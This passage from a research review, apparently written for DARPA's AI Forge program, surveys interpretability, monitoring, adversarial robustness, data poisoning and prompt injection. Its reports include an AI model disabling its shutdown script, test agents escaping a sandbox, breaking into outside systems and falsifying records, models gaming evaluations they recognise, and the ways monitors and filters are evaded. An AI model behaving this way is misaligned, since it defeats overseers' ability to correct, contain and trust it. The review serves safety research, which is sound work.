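Some of the guide's premises are open research questions. In the challenge on steerable models, DARPA argues that preventing failures of intent requires going beyond "external wrappers," safeguards that surround a model without changing it. That is plausible, since a model that can signal when it needs help may avoid mistakes that an outside monitor misses. But buyers of closed models often have no option but external wrappers, and AI Forge's researchers will often be in the same position. DARPA's own earlier work on aircraft taxiing also used outside monitors to make an unreliable component safer.

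DARPA's most debatable claim is about continual learning, in which a system keeps updating itself from the data it encounters in use. DARPA "takes the position that the operational benefits of continual learning outweigh the risks," and asks researchers to make continual learning secure. It argues that periodic retraining is often too slow when threats change quickly. For example, if an enemy changes its radio jamming every few hours, a system updated only once a month may be useless.

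The argument is stronger for some systems than for others. A jamming detector that learns a false pattern might miss a signal, while a targeting aid that learns one might direct fire at civilians. DARPA also compares continual learning only with periodic retraining, but a system can often use new information without changing its model, for example by looking up the latest road reports before it plans a route. An enemy can falsify those reports too, but deleting a bad report is much easier than removing its influence from a trained model.

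Continual learning also conflicts with the control thrust, in which DARPA wants officials to know exactly what is running and what has changed since the last version. A system that keeps learning has no fixed version to test or approve. Researchers might solve this by letting it learn only within tested limits, or by saving regular copies so that operators can restore an earlier one. AI Forge could have asked them to determine which military uses have benefits that outweigh the risks, instead of assuming the answer.

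## Can interpretability research predict when an AI system will fail?

Researchers can predict some failures from a model's internal activity, mostly kinds they already have examples of. They can't yet say how often a frontier model will fail in real use, or rule out a flaw that nobody has thought to look for. The most useful results of 2025 and 2026 came from combining evidence from inside a model with ordinary tests of its behavior.

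A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, it represents every word or word fragment as a list of thousands of numbers, known as activations. Anyone who runs the model on their own computers can record these numbers, but working out what they mean is hard.

### Probes

A probe is a small formula that estimates one property from the activations, such as whether a robot is about to drop a cup. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a simple one for OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and an instruction into a robot's movements. The researchers averaged the activations within each attempt at a task, then took separate averages for successful and failed attempts. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is a direction d that separates success from failure. To score a new moment with activations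 x, they calculated how far x lies along that direction:

score = d₁x₁ + d₂x₂ + d₃x₃ + …

They also fitted a logistic probe, which gives each number its own weight and converts the weighted sum into a probability. To do this, they had to decide which moments counted as warnings. If a robot failed at step 200, the 20 steps before that counted as warnings and anything before step 140 counted as normal. They left out the steps in between because it was unclear whether anything had gone wrong yet.

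A probe trained on examples from after a failure may only learn to recognize failures that have already happened, such as a dropped cup. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) therefore trains a probe on activations from before the failure, and also uses it to estimate which of ten kinds of failure is coming.

A probe can seem to predict failure when it only recognizes hard tasks. If an agent fails 60% of hard tasks and 5% of easy ones, such a probe would look accurate, but it couldn't tell which of ten attempts at the same task will fail. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) sets out a stricter test. The researchers cut off each agent's record after 1, 3, 5 or 10 turns, fitted a probe to the activations at that point, and compared it with a formula that used only the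 length of the record. No task appeared in both the training data and the test data.

Some probes predict failure before a model has written anything. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) found that a model's activations at that point carry information about whether its answer will be right. This information is harder to extract when the model reasons at length, possibly because the answer then depends more on reasoning that hasn't happened yet. That is a drawback for military use, since agents that plan operations would do a lot of reasoning.

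A probe is calibrated if, among the answers it rates 80% likely to be right, about 80% are right. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) points out that a probe can be well calibrated overall and still perform very differently on different kinds of failure, because wrong answers make up a minority of the data. A buyer worried about one kind of failure therefore needs figures for that kind.

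Probes take little extra computation because they reuse numbers that the model calculates anyway. Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how probes went from a technique for studying models to a way of monitoring them, one that often works earlier and more efficiently than software that reads the text.

But a probe detects only a correlation. If most of a robot's recorded failures happened at night, a probe may learn to detect darkness, and it will then miss the first failure in daylight. These probes also need examples of failures, just as the probes that TrojAI's evaluators built needed examples of backdoors.

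### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network trained to find meaningful patterns in a model's activations without labeled examples. It rewrites the activations as a much longer list of "features," nearly all of them zero at any moment. For example, it might turn 4,000 activations into 65,000 features, of which 50 are nonzero. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to something a person can name.

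The calculation has two steps. The encoder turns the activations x into features f, replacing negative values with zero (ReLU), and the decoder tries to rebuild the original activations from the features:

f = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Training adjusts the weights W and the constants b to make this total as small as possible:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|

The first term, the reconstruction error, is the squared distance between the original activations and the rebuilt ones. It penalizes the loss of information. If it were the only term, the network could copy the activations almost perfectly without separating the concepts mixed together in them.

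The second term is the sparsity penalty, which adds up the strengths of all the active features. It pushes the network to use few features, and a network trained on this term alone would use none. Developers usually also fix the size of the decoder's weights, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by making every feature tiny and every decoder weight huge, without using fewer features.

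The loss is the error plus λ times the total feature strength. Suppose one description of a sentence uses 5 features with a total strength of 6 and leaves an error of 1.0, while another uses 40 features with a total strength of 11 and leaves an error of 0.4. With λ = 0.1, the losses are 1.6 and 1.5, so training favors the 40-feature description. With λ = 0.2, they are 2.2 and 2.6, so it favors the 5-feature description. The features therefore depend partly on the researcher's choice of λ.

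Researchers name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on Anthropic's study of its model Claude Mythos Preview, lists features labeled "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion." These labels are guesses about what the features represent, and the formula used to find features does not reward them for being meaningful or useful.

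In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote that it had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and judged its progress largely by reconstruction error and sparsity. The team had predicted that a probe using a few readable features would work better on unfamiliar data than one using raw activations, but this was mostly false.

*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) got a similar result for detecting lies. It compared the two kinds of probe on the same layer of Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google. On most datasets, the probes using sparse features did about as well as the others or slightly worse. The exception was a setting where harmful requests put the model under pressure, in which the features seemed to help separate deception from safety-related signals.

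The Google DeepMind team still considers sparse autoencoders useful for finding things that nobody was looking for. This matters for predicting failures because a probe for a known failure can't detect an unknown one. When researchers already know what they want to detect, the team recommends collecting examples of it rather than using sparse autoencoders.

### Finding causes

Researchers use circuit tracing to try to show how features combine to produce an answer. If a model completes "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin," a trace might lead from a feature for Dallas to one for Texas, which combines with a feature for capitals to produce that answer.

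According to *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits*, a full trace of a model's computation soon becomes too large to read because a typical feature combines a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinear response. Researchers can replace a dense part of the network with a "transcoder," a wider layer trained to give nearly the same output with only a few units active. They can then calculate how much each active unit contributes to each later one and drop the weak connections.

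The result describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, researchers change a feature in the original model and see whether the behavior changes as predicted. If they replace the Texas feature with the California feature and the model answers "Sacramento," the Texas feature was part of the cause of the original answer. They should also change unrelated features by the same amount to check whether any change that large would have altered the answer.

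Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-choice questions, and it got all of them right. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user would do harm with the answer, its accuracy fell to 48.1%. They traced the drop to features for harm and refusal, which together reduced the model's attention to the correct option. When they suppressed a single refusal feature, accuracy rose to 93%.

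This is strong evidence about a cause, because changing the feature restored the behavior. But it is narrow, since it comes from an old model answering short questions, and Goel and colleagues presented it as preliminary. It doesn't establish how often the same mechanism would spoil an answer for a military analyst who asks about explosives for legitimate reasons, though it gives testers a reason to try such questions.

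Interpretability tools are still changing. The Jacobian lens, for example, estimates which concepts a model represents partway through its calculation by averaging measurements of how small internal changes affect later results. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) reported in *Circuits Updates* that some of these measurements were so noisy that they corrupted the average. Their new version mostly discards the noisy measurements and more reliably finds the intermediate concepts the model uses in its reasoning.

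### Explanations that sound right

An explanation is faithful if it describes what produced the answer. A frontier model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, is the obvious candidate for a faithful explanation. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists three ways it can be unfaithful. The model may justify an answer it reached some other way, use the text to help it calculate without describing the calculation, or hide information in innocent-looking words.

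One common test is to add something to the prompt that may change the model's answer, then check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. Suppose researchers add "a professor thinks the answer is C" to 1,000 questions, and the model switches to C on 200 of them. If its reasoning mentions the professor in only 50 of those cases, it left out a known cause in three-quarters of them. The test needs no access to activations, but it covers only the causes that researchers thought to add.

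No leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests, according to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results but measure and report them differently, so a buyer can't easily compare the two companies' models.

A model's written reasoning can be useful even when it is incomplete. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) separates the question of whether the reasoning is accurate from the question of whether a monitor can catch misbehavior by reading it. Reasoning that is mostly false could still contain the detail that reveals the misbehavior.

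The Google DeepMind team used Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning to explain why the model sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The reasoning suggested that the model was confused by conflicting instructions to finish its math problems and to allow the shutdown. To test this, the researchers stated that shutdown took priority, and the model then always complied. They did not have to examine the model's activations to form or test the hypothesis.

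A more serious case followed in July 2026, when AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that OpenAI's monitor of written reasoning wasn't running at the time. OpenAI concluded that the monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

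Outside investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research later studied about 1,300 transcripts. The agents had researched how to falsify these records, and METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of those it evaluated. Henry found no sign in the published reports that anyone had examined the main model's activations.

Written reasoning may also be getting less informative. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on December 3 that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He added that OpenAI had found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this continues, monitors will have to rely more on activations.

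### Turning activations into text

Anthropic's newest approach, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), is to have a language model describe activations in ordinary sentences. Researchers make two modified copies of the model they want to study. One turns an activation into a short text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

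The method is easier to use than a list of features, but the score doesn't measure whether an explanation is true. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that nothing in the training directly rewards faithful explanations. A false detail could survive if it helped the second copy rebuild the numbers.

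Some of the explanations are demonstrably wrong. One attributed the words "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that didn't contain them. A reader can catch that mistake by checking the text, but a similar mistake about the model's reasoning is harder to catch. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other means. The method also generates hundreds of word fragments for every activation, so it takes too much computation to monitor everything a model does.

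### Can auditors find a planted flaw?

The fairest test of an interpretability method is to hide a flaw in a model and see whether someone who doesn't know about it can find it. In a 2025 exercise, three of four human teams discovered a hidden objective that other researchers had trained into a model. But each person can take part only once, because afterwards they know the answer.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human auditors with an AI agent so that they could repeat the test. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained them not to confess. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with each model and use one extra tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behavior, and succeeded if any was right. The agent made 16 attempts per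 model with each tool, for a total of 896 trials per tool.

With chat alone, the agent found the behavior in 35.5% of trials. The best tool raised that to 58.0% without using the target model's internals. It used another AI model to write many varied openings of raw text, which the target then continued outside its usual role as an assistant.

Internal tools helped less, and only on some models. On the models that were easiest to audit, they raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained harder not to confess, they made results slightly worse. One tool, which pushed the model's activations towards honesty, cut overall success to 22.3% because the models often admitted to faults they didn't have and the auditor pursued these false leads.

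Sparse autoencoders added little on average but made a large difference in one case. With chat alone, the agent identified a model's hidden bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts. With the autoencoder's features, which led it to ask about AI policy, it succeeded in 8 of 16. The best outside tools still did better, succeeding 15 times.

Sometimes a tool found the evidence but the agent failed to use it. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder found features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. An officer with an hour's training might also fail to use such evidence.

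These results are evidence against the idea that examining a model's internals is necessarily more effective than questioning it. They are not conclusive, because the auditor was a small model that has since been surpassed, and the tools may work better for a more skilled auditor. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that flaws planted by brief extra training may be easier to find than flaws that develop naturally.

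Anthropic reported a better result for its text explanations in a different audit, of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. The model had dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe and asking for tips, all driven by one hidden motive. Without access to the training data, an automated auditor identified the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts with the explanations and in under 3% without them, even when it had other interpretability tools. Because the auditor still failed at least 85% of the time, a buyer couldn't treat its failure to find a hidden motive as evidence that a model has none.

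### Assessments before release

Interpretability has been most useful for detecting when a test result can't be trusted. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic ran its usual tests for misaligned behavior and measured a rate of 0%. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the model had become good at recognizing tests and behaving well in them. Researchers found a direction in its activations associated with being tested, and when they subtracted it, the rate of misaligned behavior rose to roughly 8%.

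This supports the plan's argument that understanding a model helps people predict its behavior, because behavioral testing alone had given the wrong answer. However, the 8% is not a forecast for real use, because the tests describe unusually tempting situations and altering a model's activations can itself cause new behavior, as the false confessions in *AuditBench* showed.

Anthropic later estimated how often this awareness goes unspoken. Its text explanations showed signs of it in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions, although the model never mentioned it. The figure was 26% on a popular programming benchmark and under 1% in real conversations from users who had allowed training on their data. The low figure for real conversations suggests that the explanations don't show these signs regardless of context.

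Other assessments examined what a model represents while it misbehaves. Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that internal evidence indicates the model is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. Better information might stop a model from deleting a file because it misjudged the file's importance, but wouldn't help if the model already represents the deletion as forbidden.

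Anthropic had an AI investigator with interpretability tools examine the transcripts from its audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, and a second model score the findings. In 43% of transcripts, the internal evidence connected awareness of being tested to a choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes behavior, or in which direction.

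A simple behavioral experiment can partly answer that question. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in a programming environment designed to tempt it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a statement that the environment was part of a benchmark. The same statement made little difference for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, with rates of 57% and 53%. The experiment was quick and used one artificial setting, but it measured an effect on behavior that the 43% figure doesn't measure.

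In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argued that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that it doesn't know about. It based this on its experience with earlier models, how it trained the current ones, and its alignment assessment. One limitation it listed is that the models may recognize tests more often than it believes. The argument is a reasoned judgment by the company that sells the models, and outsiders can't repeat its internal measurements.

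### What is an alarm worth?

False alarms become a bigger problem as failures get rarer. Suppose a military operator installs a very good failure detector that catches 95% of failures and raises a false alarm on 1% of normal actions. The agent it monitors fails on 1 action in 10,000.

In a million actions, there are 100 failures, and the detector catches 95 of them. There are also 999,900 normal actions, and it raises an alarm on 1% of those, or 9,999. That makes 10,094 alarms, of which 95 are real:

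95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.0094

Only about 0.9% of the alarms, or one in 106, are correct, even though the detector is working properly. Failures are so rare that the small percentage of normal actions it flags by mistake greatly outnumbers them.

For a supply agent that takes 3,000 steps a week, this means about 30 false alarms a week and one real failure every three weeks or so. At five minutes per alarm, an officer would spend two and a half hours a week checking them. That might be worthwhile if a failure could send a convoy down a mined road. Checking the alarms from a thousand such agents would take more than 60 full-time staff.

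The operator learns more when there is no alarm. Only 5 of the 989,906 actions without an alarm fail, so the chance of failure falls from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 200,000. This estimate holds only while the detector catches 95% of failures, and an enemy or a change in conditions could lower that figure.

An operator can get a higher share of real alarms from the same detector by using it where failures are more common. At steps where the agent fails 1 time in 100, nearly half the alarms would be real. The operator could also have software respond to alarms before a person does, for example by saving the agent's work and running a slower check. If the second check is equally accurate and makes independent mistakes, about 47% of the alarms that reach a person will be real. But the two checks together would catch only about 90% of failures, and two probes on the same activations probably wouldn't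 make independent mistakes.

For half of a single detector's alarms to be real, its developers would have to reduce false alarms to about 1 in 10,500 normal actions. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would take nearly 32,000 normal actions without a false alarm. A study that reports 95% accuracy on a dataset where half the examples are failures does not show whether a detector can meet that standard.

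### How much understanding is possible?

Researchers disagree about whether to keep trying to understand models completely. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, became the best-known optimist in October 2026. Many researchers believe that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, and this belief is the main reason for using sparse autoencoders to separate the concepts. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that these researchers misread the evidence.

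His best-known example is a neuron in an old image-recognition network that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He argues it detects a V shape common to both. In an improved version of the network, he found 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. He believes researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters.

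*Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports two skeptical replies to the essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals.

Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis. Even if he is right about individual neurons, predicting a failure requires knowing how billions of them interact on an input nobody has tried.

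Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, once hoped for a full understanding of AI models but no longer expects it. *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* quotes him as saying he didn't see a realistic world in which researchers understand enough to give "the kind of robust guarantees that some people want." The podcast host Robert Wiblin introduced an interview with Nanda by saying that nobody can tell which models, if any, to trust with operating military equipment autonomously.

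His team now starts with a specific safety problem, tries the simplest method first and keeps whatever works. Anthropic's team has made a similar change. Lindsey wrote that it had aimed to fully explain how models work, but now focuses on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Two leading teams have therefore scaled back the goal closest to the plan's "fundamental breakthroughs."

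This practical approach has critics on both sides. One longtime skeptic of the field told the Google DeepMind team that the outcome had been "entirely foreseeable." Another commenter worried that considering only plans expected to work within ten years would steer people away from major discoveries, which often come from open-ended curiosity. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post, argues that the compromise may fail at both goals. Researchers do the extra work of studying a model's internals, then compete with simpler methods on the same measures, so the work that survives may produce little understanding.

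There is a good case for spending more on behavioral testing instead of interpretability. It works on closed models, it measures what a commander cares about, and it did better in *AuditBench*. The main argument against relying on it is that models increasingly recognize tests. Behavioral testers can also discover when this happens, as the experiment with Fable 5.2 showed, but only if they happen to vary the right sentence. With Sonnet 4.5, researchers could directly suppress the model's awareness that it was being tested, without inventing a test that it would mistake for real use. That seems a strong enough reason to fund both kinds of research.

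### Would this satisfy a commander?

A commander deciding whether to use the supply agent would want a forecast such as "it chooses a dangerous road twice in 10,000 plans, usually when two road reports conflict." Interpretability can help identify the conditions under which the agent fails. Researchers might trace a bad choice to how the model handles conflicting reports, confirm the cause by changing a feature, and have testers concentrate on such cases. They would still have to count failures to estimate how often the agent fails.

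None of the 2025 and 2026 audits and assessments described above produced a forecast of this kind for a frontier model in real use. The robot probes come closest to warning of a failure, but they cover narrow tasks where everyone agrees on what counts as one. The plan was right that explanations can improve prediction, but the hoped-for result, AI predictable enough for the most dangerous military uses, is still far off.

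The military also depends on developers for most of this evidence. Anthropic could correct Sonnet 4.5's misleading score of 0% because it had access to the model's activations. A defense agency that can only send questions to a closed model would have seen the same score but could not have corrected it.

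## Can research make AI systems withstand deliberate attack?

For narrow tasks such as classifying images, researchers can prove that no change to an input below a certain size will fool a system. Nobody has a comparable proof for a general-purpose language model or an AI agent. The best defenses of 2026 make attacks on those systems take more time and resources, but a capable attacker who can keep trying still often succeeds.

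### The worst allowed change

Developers usually train a model to make as few mistakes as possible on average. That gives little protection against an attacker, who looks for the one input that fails. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, therefore described robust training as a contest between developer and attacker:

minimize over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

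Here x is an image, y is its correct label and θ stands for the model's parameters. L is the loss, which grows as the model's answer gets worse. S is the set of changes the attacker may make, and δ is one of them. The part in brackets finds the allowed change to each image that raises the loss most. The developer then chooses the parameters that make the average of these losses as low as possible.

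For images, S usually limits how much each pixel can change. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, the usual limit is 8 steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, a change most people would hardly notice.

Adversarial training solves this problem approximately. For each training image, software searches for the small change that most increases the loss, usually in about ten steps, and the model then learns from the altered image with its correct label. With this search, each training step takes about nine times as much computation, according to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*.

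If the loss were small for every change in S, no allowed attack could succeed. But the search used in training may miss the worst change, so an attacker with a better search can still fool an adversarially trained model. The best CIFAR-10 model that Mądry and colleagues trained classified 46% of images correctly under their strongest attacks. By 2024, the best accuracy under a standard set of attacks was about 75%.

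### What robustness costs

Robust models make more mistakes than ordinary ones when nobody is attacking them. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary models. The most robust CIFAR-10 model, under the usual limit on how much an attacker can alter an image, misclassified 6.4% of unaltered images, compared with 0.5% for the best ordinary model.

Part of this gap exists because the two models have different designs. When Bunzel compared models of the same or a similar design, adversarial training lowered accuracy by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet, a harder collection with 1,000 classes.

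Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose the ordinary model gets every attacked image wrong, and an enemy alters a share a of the images. The two models are equally accurate when

99.5 × (1 − a) = 93.6 × (1 − a) + 75.3 × a

which gives a ≈ 0.07. The robust model makes fewer mistakes overall only if the enemy alters more than about 7% of the images. A military buyer might still prefer it at a lower rate, because an enemy can choose which mistakes to cause and when.

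More computing power won't close the gap soon. Bartoldson and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore, a national laboratory that AI Forge excludes, trained models of many sizes and extrapolated from the results. They suggested that accuracy under attack would level off at about 90%. Reaching that level with the methods of the time would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best AI chips.

People also scored only about 90% on the attacked images. In roughly one case in ten, the attack had changed the picture so much that the original label no longer fitted. A model that disagrees with the label of such an image may be right, so part of the remaining error is a fault in the test.

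### Guarantees for images

Certified methods prove robustness instead of searching for the worst change. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) showed how to do this for any image classifier, however large. The system makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer.

Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ. The classifier gives its most common answer with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B. The system's answer then can't change if the attacker moves the image by less than

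R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For 0.9 it gives about 1.28, and for 0.1 about −1.28. With noise of 0.5 and class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1,

R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64

The radius is a distance that combines the changes to all the pixels. An attacker limited to a radius of 0.64 could change one pixel by about 163 of the 255 brightness steps, or 1,000 pixels by about 5 steps each.

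The proof works because a small change to the image moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds mostly overlap. If the attacker moves the image by 0.3, the probability of the leading answer can fall from 90% to about 75% at worst. At 0.64 it could fall to 50%, so the guarantee extends no further. These limits hold for any attacker, including one who knows exactly how the system works.

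The system has to estimate the probabilities by sampling, which takes time. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that p_A is at least 99.7%. That supports a radius of about 1.4, and 100 times as many copies would raise it only to about 2.0.

Noise also makes images harder to classify. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues' system for a radius of 0.5 got 67% of unaltered images right and could guarantee a correct answer for 49%. For a radius of 2.0, the figures were 57% and 19%.

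A real attacker may also exceed the limit. A sticker that covers 2,500 pixels and changes each by 100 steps changes the image by a distance of about 20, far outside any of these radii. The guarantee suits faint sensor interference much better than it suits the printed patches that DARPA's GARD program collected.

### Why the guarantees don't carry over to language

The formal approach needs a set S of changes that leave the right answer the same. For images, a small distance works tolerably as a stand-in for "looks the same," though Bartoldson and colleagues' results show that it sometimes fails. No simple distance works for text. Removing "not" from "do not fire on the convoy" reverses the command, while rephrasing it as "leave those trucks alone" changes every word but keeps the meaning.

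A system guaranteed to give the same answer to any two sentences that differ by one word would sometimes be wrong, because one word can change the correct answer. The guarantee would also not protect an agent from an attacker who writes an entire email for it to read, because that email is not an altered version of an original.

Searching for the worst input is also harder in text than in images, as it was for TrojAI's trigger searches. A small change in wording can cause a large, unpredictable change in behavior. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) still judged that automated methods for adapting image attacks to text were unreliable. This hinders defenders too, because they need the same search for adversarial training and testing, while attackers can also use human ingenuity.

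### Corrupted training data

An attacker can also act before a model is trained, by planting documents where its developers will collect training text. Researchers had generally assumed that the attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to corrupt.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of malicious documents needed to poison a model stays nearly constant as models get larger. This matches DARPA's warning to AI Forge applicants that a small, constant number of files can be enough. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and put 100, 250 or 500 malicious documents into the training data. The documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a trigger phrase. The attack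 worked at every model size with 250 documents but failed with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and 250 documents made up 0.00016% of their training text.

The researchers found the same pattern when they gave finished models extra training. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of malicious examples, even when the number of clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. The hidden behavior was more dangerous in these experiments, because the trigger made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse.

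DARPA's wording goes slightly beyond this evidence. Frontier models have far more than 13 billion parameters, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether a backdoor planted in early training survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In one of their experiments, further training on clean data gradually weakened the backdoor. Planting more complicated behavior, such as sabotage by an agent in particular circumstances, may also take more documents.

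Filtering the data makes the attack harder but still possible. If a filter removes 90% of malicious documents, the attacker needs to plant 2,500 to get 250 through, and 2,500 is still a tiny fraction of the documents on the internet.

The finding is more encouraging for defenses that split the data among many models and let them vote. With 101 models, an attacker has to corrupt 51 to be sure of controlling the vote, which would take roughly 5,000 to 13,000 documents if each model takes between 100 and 250. The mathematical guarantee is much weaker because it must cover the case where a single document corrupts a model. To guarantee the result against 250 documents, developers would need at least 501 models, each trained on about 0.2% of the data.

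### Hostile instructions in what an agent reads

Language models receive both their instructions and the material they read as text. In a prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing instructions in an email, web page or file that an agent will read. The supply agent, for example, might open a road report containing an order to send the convoy elsewhere.

The best public measurements come from a contest that the security company Gray Swan ran with AI developers and the British and American government testing centers. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report the results in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. In most scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and its final message to the user gave no sign of it.

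Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates per attempt ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models weren't reliably safer, and the developer's training methods seemed to matter more.

Attackers can try repeatedly. Even at a success rate of 0.5%, 600 independent attempts would give them a 95% chance of at least one success. But the attempts weren't independent, since some scenarios were much harder than others. Participants broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and never in the other 24.

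Participants in the contest also had some advantages that attackers usually lack, since they could read the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for attacks limited to one turn, not as a forecast of how often agents fail in ordinary use.

### Training and filters

Two ways to defend an agent are to train it on known attacks and to put a filter in front of it, usually a smaller model that flags suspicious text. Both defenses can score very well on a fixed collection of attacks.

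Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defenses against attackers who could adapt. Most of the defenses had been published with reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. For one model trained to resist prompt injection, the attack success rate rose from 2% on a standard benchmark to 96% under the new attacks. Of four filters, three let through more than 90% of attacks and the fourth let through 71%.

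Under Mądry and colleagues' formula, a defense has to withstand the worst allowed input, but a fixed test measures its average performance on inputs that somebody has already found. Developers then adjust the defense until it blocks those inputs, so the score improves even if the worst case stays the same. An attacker who sees the finished defense can look for inputs it doesn't block.

Collecting more attacks may not help, because a large collection can consist mostly of the same attack in different words. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports on research in which agents became easier to hijack after training on more attacks.

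A hostile instruction can look like routine office business, so a filter strict enough to catch it would also block many genuine messages. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers, who are probably the most numerous.

Models have become harder to hijack since then. By autumn 2026, attacks saved from Gray Swan's contest worked less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) of Google DeepMind argue in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that developers were not close to solving the problem, despite these low rates.

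The researchers built 100 scenarios and had a team of 16 AI agents attack the target in each one. The attackers shared notes and had up to 320 tries per scenario to make the target take an action unrelated to its task. This table gives the percentage of scenarios in which each target resisted every attempt.

| Target model | Weaker attacker, 150 tries | Strongest attacker, 150 tries | Strongest attacker, 320 tries |
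|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100 | 87 | 66 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76 | 34 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79 | 31 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17 | 3 | 1 |
| Kimi K3 | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 6 | 1 | 1 |

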